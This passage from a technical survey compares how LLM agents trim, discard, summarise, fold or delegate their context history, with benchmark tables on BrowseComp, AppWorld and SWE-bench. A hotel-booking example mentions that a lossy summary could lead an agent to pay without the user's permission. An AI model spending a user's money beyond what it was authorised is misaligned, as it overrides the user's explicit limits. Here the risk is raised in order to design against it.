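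When the history exceeds its budget, the harness trims the oldest finished action episode in stages, deleting long listings first, then smaller results such as file contents, then the rest. It trims exploratory episodes only when no finished action episodes remain, and never deletes one while an action that depends on it is still in the history. It always keeps the user's messages. Trimming requires no model call, but the agent writes the descriptions, and they can be wrong in the same way as a summary.

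Semenov and Dorofeev ran GPT-5.4 through whole benchmarks in one continuous session with an 80,000-token budget and compared this with starting a fresh session for every task.

| Benchmark | One session with CWL | Fresh session per task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 68.25% | 68.40% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 50 tasks | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% |
| LongCLI Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% |

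The Terminal-Bench session covered 89 tasks and 80 million tokens without a measurable loss. But the tasks were independent, so the agent needed nothing from earlier ones. A harness that wiped the history between tasks would have matched the baseline. The session shows that leftover context from earlier tasks did little harm under CWL, but it didn't test whether the dependency labels save the right information.

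A smaller trial with linked tasks in three software projects came closer to testing this, but it had only one run per method. CWL cost 23% less than summarisation. In the Linux kernel project, the CWL agent still had the code details it needed for the second task, while the summarising agent had to look them up again. The CWL agent got stuck in a loop on the fourth task and needed human help.

This method depends on the agent labelling its steps correctly. If the agent marks an exploration as an action, the harness deletes it too early, and if the agent forgets to name a dependency, the harness may delete facts that an unfinished action still needs. Semenov and Dorofeev did not measure how often either error happens. They saw agents rush or repeat their exploration, but could not tell whether the labelling was the cause.

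Deleting actions first also relies on the agent being able to see their results later. This works in programming, where an edit stays in the file, but on the web an action may produce a booking reference that the site shows only once. CWL would delete that reference before the baggage rules, which the agent could look up again.

### Dropping everything at a threshold

Discard-all, the bluntest rule, deletes every earlier tool call and result and lets the agent continue. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applied it to a search agent whenever the history passed 80% of the window, and the agent scored 67.6 on BrowseComp. A milder version deletes only the oldest 75% of the tool calls. Discard-all is still in use. *Jais 3* (2026), published in November, applies it at 95,000 tokens.

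Discard-all effectively restarts the agent partway through a task. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), whose agent kept only the question and a minimal description of the task, reports a gain of 10.6 points on BrowseComp. The paper suggests that an overflowing context is often a sign that the agent chose a poor search plan early on, and restarting lets it choose a better one. The agent can also do far more work, and runs with this rule averaged 302 steps in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

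The agent may spend some of those steps on dead ends it has already explored, because it has no record of them. Xia and colleagues found that lowering the threshold further reduces inconclusive endings but leaves more runs unfinished. The gains are also smaller on harder questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026) combined discard-all with a check of the final answer and gained 14.0 points on BrowseComp, but only 6.8 on its own benchmark, which requires longer searches.

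Discard-all suits BrowseComp because the agent only reads public pages, so its actions change nothing and it can find everything again. If an agent had just paid for a flight, discard-all would erase its only record of the payment.

### Testing whether an observation is recoverable

An observation is safe to delete if the agent could get the same information again. The source must still hold the same content, the agent must still be able to identify which call to make, and repeating the call must be harmless and within budget. If any of these conditions fails, the harness should keep the important lines or store a copy outside the context.

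The agent Manus follows a simple version of this test. According to *Manus Context Engineering*, its harness may drop the text of a web page if the address stays in the context, and the contents of a document if the file path stays. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter harness that deletes a result only if the tool that produced it has declared a way to recover it. It deletes a failed result only after saving a log entry, because a deleted failure would otherwise look like something the agent never tried.

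Repeating a call can take more work than it appears to, because the agent may have to recover other results first (*Dude, Where's My State?*, 2026). For instance, to see the flight list again, the agent must know the date format and airport name that the search form accepts.

Five observations from the flight task, extended through to the booking, come out differently.

| Observation | Can the agent get it again? | What to keep |
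|---|---|---|
| The airline's public baggage rules | Yes, from the same address | The address, and the €45 fee to save a visit |
| A one-time sign-in code from the user's email | No, a new request produces a different code | The code until the agent has used it, then nothing |
| The list of flights and prices | Only in its current state, since prices may have changed | The direct flights, their prices and the time |
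| The form's error about the date format | Only by making the same mistake again | One line with the accepted format |
| The confirmation of payment for flight B | Not by repeating the call, which could buy a second ticket | The booking reference, the amount and the fact that payment succeeded |

If a page has changed, the agent should reload it to get current information such as today's price, following the advice in Mason's marker. To show what the price was an hour ago, it needs a stored copy. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) provides such copies by moving the original result to an archive and leaving a note and a reference in the context. It returns the archived text on request without running the tool again.

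### Trimming controls on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic offers a built-in service for all its current Claude models that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders marking their removal. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing begins by default when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The service keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results. Older calls stay visible unless the developer clears them too. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, uses the same defaults in its *ClearToolUsesEdit* setting.

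The developer can change the threshold, the number of results to keep, and the minimum amount to clear. If the service can't clear that minimum, it clears nothing, which avoids small deletions whose savings don't make up for the lost caching.

In the flight example, the ninth call has 45,600 tokens, and the default would clear nothing from it. With a threshold of 30,000, the service would clear the web search results, the three copies of the form and the list of flights, leaving 18,600 tokens plus the markers. The prices and the baggage fee would remain because they happen to be on the last three pages. If the agent opened one more flight, the service would clear the price of flight A.

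Developers can also name tools whose results the service must never clear, and the recoverability test is a natural way to choose them. But the setting applies to all of a tool's results, and a browser tool returns both the baggage rules and the payment confirmation. A developer could create a separate tool for payment and protect its results. Alternatively, the model can save facts to a file with Anthropic's memory tool, and it receives a warning to do so as the threshold approaches.

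Clearing happens on Anthropic's servers, so the developer's program still holds the full history. On the newest models, it also avoids a problem with trimming in the harness, where editing an earlier turn can invalidate the model's stored reasoning in every later turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, Anthropic rejects a request that contains invalidated reasoning unless the developer has agreed to drop it.

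When Anthropic launched the service in 2025, it reported in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the window. Anthropic did not publish the tasks or the underlying scores, and it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer using a current model would need to measure the benefit again.

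## Replacing old history with a summary

A summary could reduce the old pages of the flight search to a few sentences, but the model that writes it may leave out the baggage fee or get it wrong.

### The summarisation loop

The coding agent Pi follows a typical procedure. Its harness normally checks the length of the history after the agent has finished answering a user's message, and it also acts if a request overflows the window partway through. According to Earendil, compression then takes three steps:

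1. The harness sets aside the most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens by default.
2. It sends everything older to a model in a separate request, with instructions to write a structured summary of the goal, the progress and the key decisions.
3. It builds the next call from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary and the recent messages in their original wording.

A cheaper model can write the summary because the summary request doesn't use the cached conversation. In the agent's next call, the prompt-cache discount then applies only to the system prompt and tool definitions.

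When the history next grows too long, the older text includes the first summary. Let Sₖ be the k-th summary, Nₖ₊₁ the turns that have since become old enough to summarise, f the summarising model and P its instructions. The update rule is

Sₖ₊₁ = f(Sₖ, Nₖ₊₁; P)

where S₀ is empty. The turns behind Sₖ do not appear on the right-hand side. If S₁ leaves out the baggage fee, S₂ can't restore it unless the agent has looked it up again in the meantime. A fact that S₁ does include still has to survive every later rewrite. If each rewrite independently kept a given fact 95% of the time, the fact would survive ten rewrites only 60% of the time. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, note that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns its users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

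Agents often store the full transcript but don't send it to the model again. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn an 800,000-token transcript into a new 100,000-token summary would cost $13 at July 2026 prices and take about 26 minutes. A shorter summary would cost less, but the transcript would eventually outgrow the summarising model's context window. The agent therefore permanently loses whatever the summary omits, unless the harness lets it search the stored transcript or it can reopen the original page.

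### What the summary must hold

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, set three requirements for whatever a web agent carries forward. It must show how far the task has got, include the information that will matter, and keep that information until the agent needs it. For a summary, this means five kinds of content:

- The user's instruction with all its limits, word for word. The harness can copy this itself, which is safer than relying on a model to repeat it.
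- The facts found so far, each with the address of its page, so that the agent can check the fact or read more.
- The subgoals that are done and those that are still open.
- The approaches that failed, and why. Without the reason, the agent can't tell whether a small change would make an approach work.
- The present state of the page or account, such as whether the agent is signed in and whether it has paid. The recent turns may not show this.

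### From a 30-turn search to 300 words

Suppose the user next asks for a hotel in Oslo, and the search takes 30 turns. The fixed prompt is 3,000 tokens and each turn adds 5,000, so the context reaches 153,000 tokens. The harness keeps the last three turns and has a model summarise the first 27. During those 27 turns, the agent looked closely at four hotels and signed in to a booking site. The harness also stores each page's address under a number, so the summary can refer to "page 19".

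> **Instruction, word for word**
>
> "Find me a hotel in Oslo from 14 to 17 March for at most €130 a night including breakfast, no more than 15 minutes' walk from the central station. Reserve a room that I can cancel for free. Don't pay anything in advance without asking me."
>
> **Facts found**
>
> Prices were seen today, and walking times are from the map on page 17.
>
> - Hotel Havn (page 19) costs €98 a night and is 14 minutes' walk from the station. Cancellation is free until 12 March, and payment is on arrival. Breakfast costs €18 a day (page 21), so three nights with breakfast come to €348.
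> - Hotel Fjell (page 14) costs €112 a night with breakfast, or €336 in total, and is 9 minutes' walk from the station. Cancellation is free until 10 March, but the hotel takes full payment at booking.
> - Hotel Park (page 11) is ruled out because it gives no refunds.
> - Hotel Elv (page 16) is ruled out because it is 25 minutes' walk from the station.
>
> **Done**
>
> The agent compared the four hotels, chose Hotel Havn, signed in to the booking site and selected a room.
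>
> **Open**
>
> The agent still has to enter the guest's details, check that the last page requires no deposit, submit the reservation once, and tell the user the total and the cancellation deadline. If the site requires a deposit, the agent must ask the user first.
>
> **Failed approaches**
>
> - The booking site's "near station" filter let Hotel Elv through because it measures distance in a straight line. The agent should use the map's walking time instead.
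> - Hotel Havn's own website rejected the dates twice because it requires four nights. The booking site accepts three.
>
> **Present state**
>
> The agent is signed in to the user's account on the booking site, with prices in euros and one room at Hotel Havn selected with breakfast. It has not yet reserved the room or paid anything.

The summary replaces 135,000 tokens with about 500, so the next call is about 18,500 tokens long. The choice of hotel depends on the last sentence of the instruction. Hotel Fjell is €12 cheaper and closer to the station, but it requires payment in advance. If the summary had shortened the instruction to "a cheap hotel near the station with free cancellation", the agent could have switched to Hotel Fjell and paid without permission.

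The summary leaves out reviews, photographs and room sizes. If the user later asks for a hotel with a gym, the agent will have to reopen the pages, which it can do quickly using the page numbers.

### Revising the instructions after failures

General instructions for summarising can miss what a particular environment requires. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACON*, use failed runs to improve them. The method dates from October 2025 and appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It works as follows:

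1. The agent attempts each training task twice, once with its full history and once with summaries.
2. For each task that succeeds only with the full history, an LLM compares the two records and explains what the summaries lost or distorted.
3. The LLM uses these explanations to write five new versions of the instructions, and the researchers keep the version that works best on a subset of the training tasks.
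4. An optional second step examines runs that succeeded with summaries, identifies what the agent actually used, and revises the instructions to produce shorter summaries.

The method doesn't retrain any model, so it also works with closed models. The revision cost less than $2 per benchmark. Running the training tasks for AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, cost about another $20.

One AppWorld task shows the kind of loss the revision corrects. The user had received invitations to an expense-sharing app by text message and wanted the agent to accept those from known contacts and delete the rest. Under the original instructions, the summary recorded that the agent had retrieved the messages and the senders' details but included none of that information. Under the revised instructions, it listed the message numbers, the senders' names and phone numbers, the date and the remaining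 steps. It also included the user's phone password, which the harness should store somewhere safer.

The main tests used GPT-4.1 as both agent and summariser. OfficeBench covers work with documents, spreadsheets and email. In the third test, on question answering, the agent uses a search tool to answer eight factual questions in one run. The harness wrote a summary whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 on the question-answering test, and kept only the latest action and result verbatim. The table shows the success rate (for question answering, the share of exactly correct answers) and the average peak context in tokens, excluding the system prompt.

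| Test | Full history | General instructions | Revised, first step | Revised, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 56.0%, 9,930 | 43.5%, 6,930 | 51.2%, 7,170 | 56.5%, 7,330 |
| OfficeBench | 76.8%, 7,270 | 71.6%, 4,400 | 74.7%, 4,930 | 72.6%, 4,540 |
| Eight questions | 36.6%, 10,350 | 37.6%, 4,730 | 37.3%, 4,710 | 33.5%, 4,650 |

On AppWorld, revising the summary instructions restored all the overall success that general summaries had lost, and peak context size was 26% lower than with full history. Compared with full history, the agent solved seven more easy and medium tasks but six fewer hard ones (19 of 63 instead of 25). GPT-5-chat's success rate on hard tasks also fell, from 47.6% to 33.3%. Its overall rate was 66.7% with full history and 62.5% with the best revised summaries.

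On the eight questions, revision brought no clear gain over general instructions. On AppWorld, a third step of revision lowered the success rate to 47.0%. The success rate of GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, rose from 35.7% to 42.3% on AppWorld with the first-step instructions, but its share of correct answers on the eight questions fell from 33.0% to 23.8% with revised summaries.

The method did best on WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks in which the agent reads pages as accessibility trees. GPT-4.1 completed 25 of 70 tasks with full history, 30 with general summaries and 34 with revised ones, while its peak context fell from 13,280 tokens to about 8,000. Summaries may have helped most here because web pages contain more irrelevant text than the other environments. The four-task difference between the two kinds of summary is weak evidence that the revised instructions are better. The peaks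 in all of these tests are far below the hundreds of thousands of tokens that a long run can accumulate.

#### An agent that kept making unauthorised calls

In one AppWorld task, GPT-4.1-mini had to delete every PDF file in a folder. With its full history in context, it tried to list the folder without signing in and received an "unauthorised" error. It then signed in and obtained an access token, but left it out of the next request. It called a function that did not exist, signed in again and tried again to list the folder without the token. After several more unauthorised calls, it marked the task as failed.

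In the run with compression, the summary reduced these attempts to the login requirements, a warning against needless logins and the open question of how to pass the token. The agent then included the token in its request for the file list and deleted the files. Kang and colleagues conclude that the summary prevented redundant exploration and made the requirements clear. This fits Gumaan's finding that small models tend to copy failed calls in their history, although with only one pair of runs, the difference could be luck.

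#### What the summaries cost

Kang and colleagues estimate that an AppWorld task cost $0.331 with full history and $0.285 with summaries from Qwen3-14B, a small model they had trained to imitate GPT-4.1's summaries. Using GPT-4.1 to write the summaries cost about $0.045 per task, which would cancel nearly all of that saving. The success rate was 50.0% with the small model's summaries and 51.2% with GPT-4.1's. The cost estimate leaves out prompt caching, which would favour the full history. In a separate test on the researchers' own hardware, summarising lengthened the median task from 73 to 88 seconds.

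### Separating search from browsing

A harness can also put less text into the history between summaries. Some search agents fetch every page that a search returns, although most of those pages are useless. SLIM, the system presented in *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025), separates searching from browsing. Its search tool returns only the title, address and a short snippet for each of ten results. Its browsing tool opens one page the agent chooses and returns the passage that best matches the agent's query. Every 50 turns, the model summarises the whole conversation and continues from the summary alone.

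SLIM was compared with two systems that open all ten pages after each search. One follows ReAct and adds the text of every page to the history. The other, Search-o1, has a model condense the pages first. All three used OpenAI's o3 on 300 BrowseComp questions.

| System and turn limit | Correct | Searches and page fetches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 10 turns | 7.0% | 23 | $0.18 |
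| Search-o1, 50 turns | 48.3% | 306 | $1.43 |
| Search-o1, 100 turns | 55.7% | 457 | $2.47 |
| SLIM, 50 turns | 44.7% | 37 | $0.56 |
| SLIM, 150 turns | 56.0% | 76 | $1.25 |

The ReAct agent usually overflowed its context window and then had to answer without tools. It scored lower than o3 without search, which answered 17.0% of questions correctly. SLIM beat Search-o1 by about eight points at a similar cost, and Search-o1 had to spend twice as much to match it.

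Much of SLIM's advantage comes from its tools rather than its summaries. With a limit of 50 turns, which ends a run before the first summary, SLIM answered 44.7% of questions correctly at $0.56 per question, compared with 40.0% at $0.80 for Search-o1 with 25 turns. SLIM also led by six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its runs there averaged 11 tool calls, so they would rarely have reached a summary.

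To isolate the effect of the summaries, Yen and colleagues replaced them with discard-all at the same 50-turn mark, using GLM-4.7 Flash. Summaries scored 17.3% on BrowseComp, against 14.0% for discarding, and 20.7% against 14.3% on DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark. Discarding scored higher on three other benchmarks by a point or less, but runs there averaged between 5 and 28 tool calls, so most probably ended before either method took effect. A record of earlier work therefore seems to help on long searches, at least for this model.

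SLIM also made fewer unsupported claims. When o3 gave a wrong answer on BrowseComp using SLIM, 19.0% of the claims in its explanation had no support in the pages it had seen, compared with 46.8% for Search-o1. However, SLIM declined to answer in 27.7% of runs, compared with 4.3% for Search-o1. In 30.7% of SLIM runs, some of which may also be refusals, the right answer appeared in a tool result but the agent didn't use it. The researchers did not measure how often a summary had dropped the answer.

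### Adding notes instead of rewriting them

AMBER changes the update rule so that nothing the agent has written down can disappear. After choosing each action, the agent writes a note, mₜ, and the harness adds it to the end of a list:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ‖ [mₜ]

Here Cₜ is the list of notes at step t, and ‖ joins the new note to it. The next call contains the task, the current page and every note so far, but not the old pages or reasoning.

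The model has to learn which information to note. Savadikar and colleagues first trained it on successful runs to which GPT-5.5 had added suitable notes, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on WebArena Lite, a subset of WebArena, but left out the GitLab tasks. The success rates are averages over five runs of up to 30 steps each.

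| What the agent carries forward | 9B model | 27B model | Prompt at step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no training | 34.2% | 45.4% | 90,000 tokens |
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% | 9,000 tokens |
| One memory, rewritten at every step | 32.8% | 46.8% | 4,000 tokens |
| Notes added at every step (AMBER) | 36.9% | 48.8% | 7,400 tokens |

AMBER had the highest average for both models, though with the 27B model its lead over rewriting was within the variation between runs. It also beat the full history at about a twelfth of the length, but that comparison favours AMBER because Savadikar and colleagues trained it and did not train a full-history agent. Without training, AMBER's procedure lowered the 9B model's success rate from 34.2% to 21.8% and the 27B model's from 45.4% to 35.8%. People who use a model without this training therefore can't expect the same benefit from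 asking it for notes.

The agent that rewrote its memory could have kept every fact too, but only by copying each one into every new version. When the site rejected an action, the agent recorded the error, but the record was still in memory two steps later in only 26% of runs and five steps later in fewer than 1%. The agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 under AMBER, and repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3%.

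Facts disappeared in the same way. One task was to find which reviewers had praised a product's resistance to fingerprints, and the two relevant reviews were too far apart to appear on screen together. Both agents noted the first reviewer, Rachel. When the rewriting agent found the second, T. Gannon, it left Rachel out of its new memory and answered with only Gannon's name.

Better training examples reduced these losses. Savadikar and colleagues had a second model check the example memories for missing facts and send them back for revision. This raised the rewriting agent's success rate with the 9B model to 35.6%, close to AMBER's 36.9%. Adding notes therefore helps mainly because it is easier to learn than rewriting.

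An append-only list keeps mistakes as well. In one run, the agent noted several times that a post still needed an upvote when it had already upvoted the post. The list also grows without limit, so a run of several hundred steps would need some way to shorten it.

An agent that rewrites its memory at every step does so up to 30 times in 30 steps, whereas Pi might write a single summary. Occasional summaries should therefore lose less information than the rewriting agent did. The harness can still apply AMBER's rule to the parts that must not change. In the hotel example, it could copy the facts and failed approaches word for word and let the model add to them, while the model rewrites only the open subgoals and the present state.

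### How much a summary can hold

Even with perfect instructions, a short summary can't answer every possible question about a long history. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this limit with a game in which a summariser reads the history and writes a message of at most B bits. A reader then has to answer a question from the message alone, and the summariser did not know the question in advance.

Computer scientists have long studied the same problem as one-way communication. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message. The main theorem of *Context Compaction Theory* states that both problems need the same minimum message length:

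B\*(μ, ε) = R→(μ, ε)

Here μ is a known probability distribution over histories and questions, and ε is the largest average error allowed. B\* is the size of the smallest summary that meets this limit, and R→ is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob meet it. A second version of the theorem covers the worst case instead of the average. The summariser and reader do exactly what Alice and Bob do, so known limits on communication also apply to summaries.

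Suppose an agent has tried 1,000 of a million possible search queries and must later tell whether it has tried any given query. An error-free record needs at least 1,000 × log₂(1,000), or about 10,000 bits. A plain list of the queries, at 20 bits each, takes 20,000. No summarising instruction can make an error-free record smaller than the minimum, so the harness has to leave enough space in the context window, accept errors or store the record elsewhere.

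A second theorem compares rewriting with trimming. Suppose the history may contain any selection from 1,024 possible items, each 10 bits long, and the question is which ones it contains. A method that can only keep or delete items needs room for all of them, or 10,240 bits, while one that can write anything needs 1,024 bits, one yes or no for each possible item. Rewriting can therefore need much less space for some questions, but the theorem doesn't show that a language model will find such an efficient form.

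Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a working system comes to the limit. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's built-in compaction service summarise them. They told the service that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. In three runs of 200 questions, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, the error rate was 2%. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time using the same space as the summary.

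The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long and described the general kinds of address on the list. Arbitrary addresses are among the hardest things to put into prose, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary task summaries. It does suggest that an agent should store a long list in a file and check it with a program.

The theory covers a single compression. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that later compressions can only lose more information, but how quickly errors grow remains an open problem. They also assume that the question does not depend on the summary. In a real run it often does, because an agent chooses its next step based on the summary. The theory also requires the reader to answer from the summary alone, while a web agent can often reopen a page.

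The bounds also concern only the information in the message. A language model may still fail to write a sufficient message or to read one correctly. In the game, a larger budget can never make the best possible answer worse, so the theory can't explain results such as those on WebVoyager, where GPT-4.1 completed more tasks with summaries than with its full history.

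## Letting the agent or a separate manager decide what to keep

Most of the methods described so far shorten the history when it reaches a set length. This can delete a price while the agent is still comparing flights, or keep a finished search because the history is still short. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) argue that only the model can detect when a task has just finished, so it should choose when to compress. A developer can give the agent tools to compress its history, with or without training it to use them, or have a second model edit the history.

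### Delegating to a sub-agent

With isolation, the main agent decides what to keep before the work begins. It gives a sub-agent an instruction and keeps only its answer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent in Anthropic's coding agent starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits the whole history. A fresh start uses fewer tokens, but the instruction must include everything the sub-agent needs.

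Instructions often fall short of this. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions that asked for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent searched for all of them, or a main agent without search tools had to pass them to sub-agents running the same model. Both methods averaged 77% on facts from before the models' training cutoffs. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and delegation scored 66%. The largest drop, from 89% to 35%, was for GPT-5 on economic growth figures for 2025.

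Some main agents added false details to the instruction. One asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a book. Another main agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason, because its sub-agent had not reported that it could not open a World Bank page. Main agents also rejected correct answers. One sub-agent correctly gave 2016 as the year of a novel, but the main agent remembered 2022 and overruled it. Telling sub-agents to report failed retrievals helped only a little.

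These tasks were short. A five-book question allowed the single agent at most 25 tool calls, so its history had little time to flood the context window. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of delegation better than its benefit on long tasks.

### Context folding

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a single model to delegate to itself. A run works as follows:

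1. The agent plans in a main thread. When it reaches a subtask that will use many tokens, it calls a branch tool with a short label and a detailed instruction.
2. It works on the subtask in the branch, where it can still see the main thread. It can't open a further branch from there.
3. It calls a return tool with a message describing the outcome.
4. The harness removes everything between the two calls and adds the message to the main thread.

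The main thread stays unchanged while the branch is open, so its stored computation remains usable. In one example, four branches reduced the history from 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

#### Rewarding good folding

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, by having it attempt each task eight times. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1 and a failed one 0. This reward alone taught the model to fold badly. It left long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. They therefore added penalties for particular tokens:

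- Once the main thread fills more than half the window, its tokens receive −1, except in turns that open a branch.
- If GPT-5-nano judges that the agent went beyond its instruction in a branch, all tokens in that branch receive −0.2.
- Tokens in a turn with a failed tool call receive −1.

With R as the attempt's reward and Q as the penalty, the training signal for a token is

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

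The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the eight attempts, and "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. A failed attempt already has a reward of 0, so penalties don't lower it further. In a successful attempt, a penalty of −1 makes training treat the tokens it applies to as if they came from a failed attempt.

On BrowseComp-Plus, training on success alone lowered the share of runs that finished within the context limit from 80.6% to 73.8%, and the main thread grew from 12,200 to 22,300 tokens. With the penalties, 93.5% of runs finished and the main thread averaged 7,800 tokens.

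#### Results against full history and summaries

The folding and summarising agents each had a window of 32,768 tokens. The folding agent could open up to ten branches, and the summarising agent could summarise up to ten times. The longest full-history runs had a window of 327,680 tokens, equal to the total allowance of each of the other two agents.

| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
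|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,680 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, trained on success | 32,768 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history, trained on success | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, trained on success | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,768 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained on success | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with penalties | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

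Without training, the folding agent did worse than the agent that kept a long full history. With the complete training, it led by eight points on BrowseComp-Plus, which is only 12 of 150 questions. On software repairs it led by three tasks out of 500, so the main gain there is a context window one tenth the size. The folding agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained full-history agent on both benchmarks, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

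In the fairest comparison, where both agents were trained on success alone, folding beat summarising by 4.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The rest of folding's lead came from penalties that the summarising agent did not receive.

### Why training a model to summarise can fail

Unlike a search result, a summary is written by the model itself, which then reads it in later steps. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoldAct* that each training update therefore also changes the model's later inputs. If an update makes summaries worse, later steps lack information and more runs fail. The next update is then based on those failed runs, which can make the summaries even worse.

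Summaries also receive little of the training signal, because ordinary training spreads the reward over every token the model wrote. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they receive about 10% of the signal, even though one missing fact can ruin a run. When a run fails, the reward doesn't show whether the summary was bad or the agent misused a good one.

FoldAct gives summaries and actions separate losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce, and adds a third:

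L = L(summary) + L(action) + L(consistency)

The summary loss has its own reward, which is +0.2 for a summary the agent used in a successful run and −0.2 for one the model wrote with no information to summarise. Any summary used in a successful run gets the positive reward, regardless of which facts it kept. The consistency loss pushes the model to act the same way with the shortened history as with the full one, which the training program stores. It compares how likely the model's output is given each history.

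Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the consistency loss, the model began writing long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, training stayed stable, but each step took 934 seconds instead of 98. Both versions trained on only half the turns of each run to save computation. Training on every turn with the full history took about 4,850 seconds per step and ran out of memory.

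The gains in accuracy are mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, FoldAct gave exactly the right answer 29.5% of the time, compared with 22.7% for ASearcher, the best of the other trained agents. But ASearcher led by 41.5 to 38.5 on F1, which gives credit for partial matches. On PopQA, a set of simpler factual questions, removing the consistency loss made almost no difference. The results support using the consistency loss to stabilise training, but Shao and colleagues did not test the separate losses alone, so it is unclear how much the weak signal for summaries matters.

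### Prompting an agent to prune its own history

Developers who can't train a model can still give it the tools. *Active Context Compression* (Verma, 2026) describes Focus, a system in which the agent calls one tool to mark the start of an investigation and another to end it. In the second call, the agent writes down what it tried, what it learned and how the attempt ended. The harness adds this summary to a "Knowledge" block at the top of the context and deletes the messages since the start mark, including any error messages from failed attempts.

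Verma ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without Focus on five software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, chosen for their long problem descriptions. Both agents fixed three of the five. Focus cut total token use by 22.7%, from 14.9 million to 11.5 million, with an average of six compressions per task.

Five tasks are too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. With three successes out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The token saving is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one task. Focus saved 18% to 57% of tokens on four tasks but used 110% more on the fifth, a repair to Pylint, a Python code checker. That repair needed much trial and error, and the agent sometimes deleted details it then had to find again. It made 136 model calls instead of 63. Without this task, the overall saving would have been about 44%. The experiment does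 show that a model can follow the procedure, and that pruning can use more tokens than it saves.

Verma describes the agent as free to choose when to compress, but the prompt told it to do so every 10 to 15 tool calls, and the harness sent a reminder after 15. With a gentler prompt, the agent compressed only once or twice per task and saved 6%. It scored 60%, compared with 80% for the full-history agent.

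Stronger models need less pressure to compress their context. Busch and colleagues gave seven current models two context tools and one paragraph of guidance, then ran each through three sessions of 101 to 115 turns. The sessions mixed coding and scientific problems with facts the model had to recall later. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced its history with a summary three or four times per session. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra also made large cuts, and Fable made many small ones. Sonnet made a large cut in only one session, while Haiku and Muse Wonder never did.

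Without the tools, sessions ended with between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens in context. Models that used the tools mostly stayed below 100,000, usually without a significant drop in score. With them, Opus 5.5 matched its success rate in Claude Code and cost 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, and 49% less than Claude Code with default settings. Some other models compressed so often that the extra costs reduced the saving.

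A harness can also tell the agent how full its context is without forcing it to compress. In *Memex(RL)* (2026), each observation ends with the current context length and the limit, and training penalises the agent for exceeding that limit. The agent can delay compression if it has nearly finished. *ACM* (2026) instead trains on examples of when to compress and when not to. It helps weaker models little, because they tend to fail within a few turns, before there is much to compress.

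### A separate manager for an unchanged agent

If the agent is a closed model that manages its history badly, a second model can manage the history instead. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the manager. In their system, AdaCoM, the manager reads the history after every turn and returns a list of edits. Each edit replaces one or more messages with new text or deletes them. The agent then continues from the edited history.

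The manager first learned the format from examples generated by larger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when the agent's final answer was correct. The manager lost reward if the history grew too long or if the agent made the same tool call twice in a row, since a repeat suggests the manager had removed something useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, it also gained reward when the agent's next search found a document that the benchmark marks as relevant.

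Yi and colleagues trained one manager for each of four agents and tested them on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with three runs per question.

| Agent | Full history | Agent prunes its own history, untrained | Trained manager, summaries only | Trained manager, free edits | Average history after free edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 16.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |
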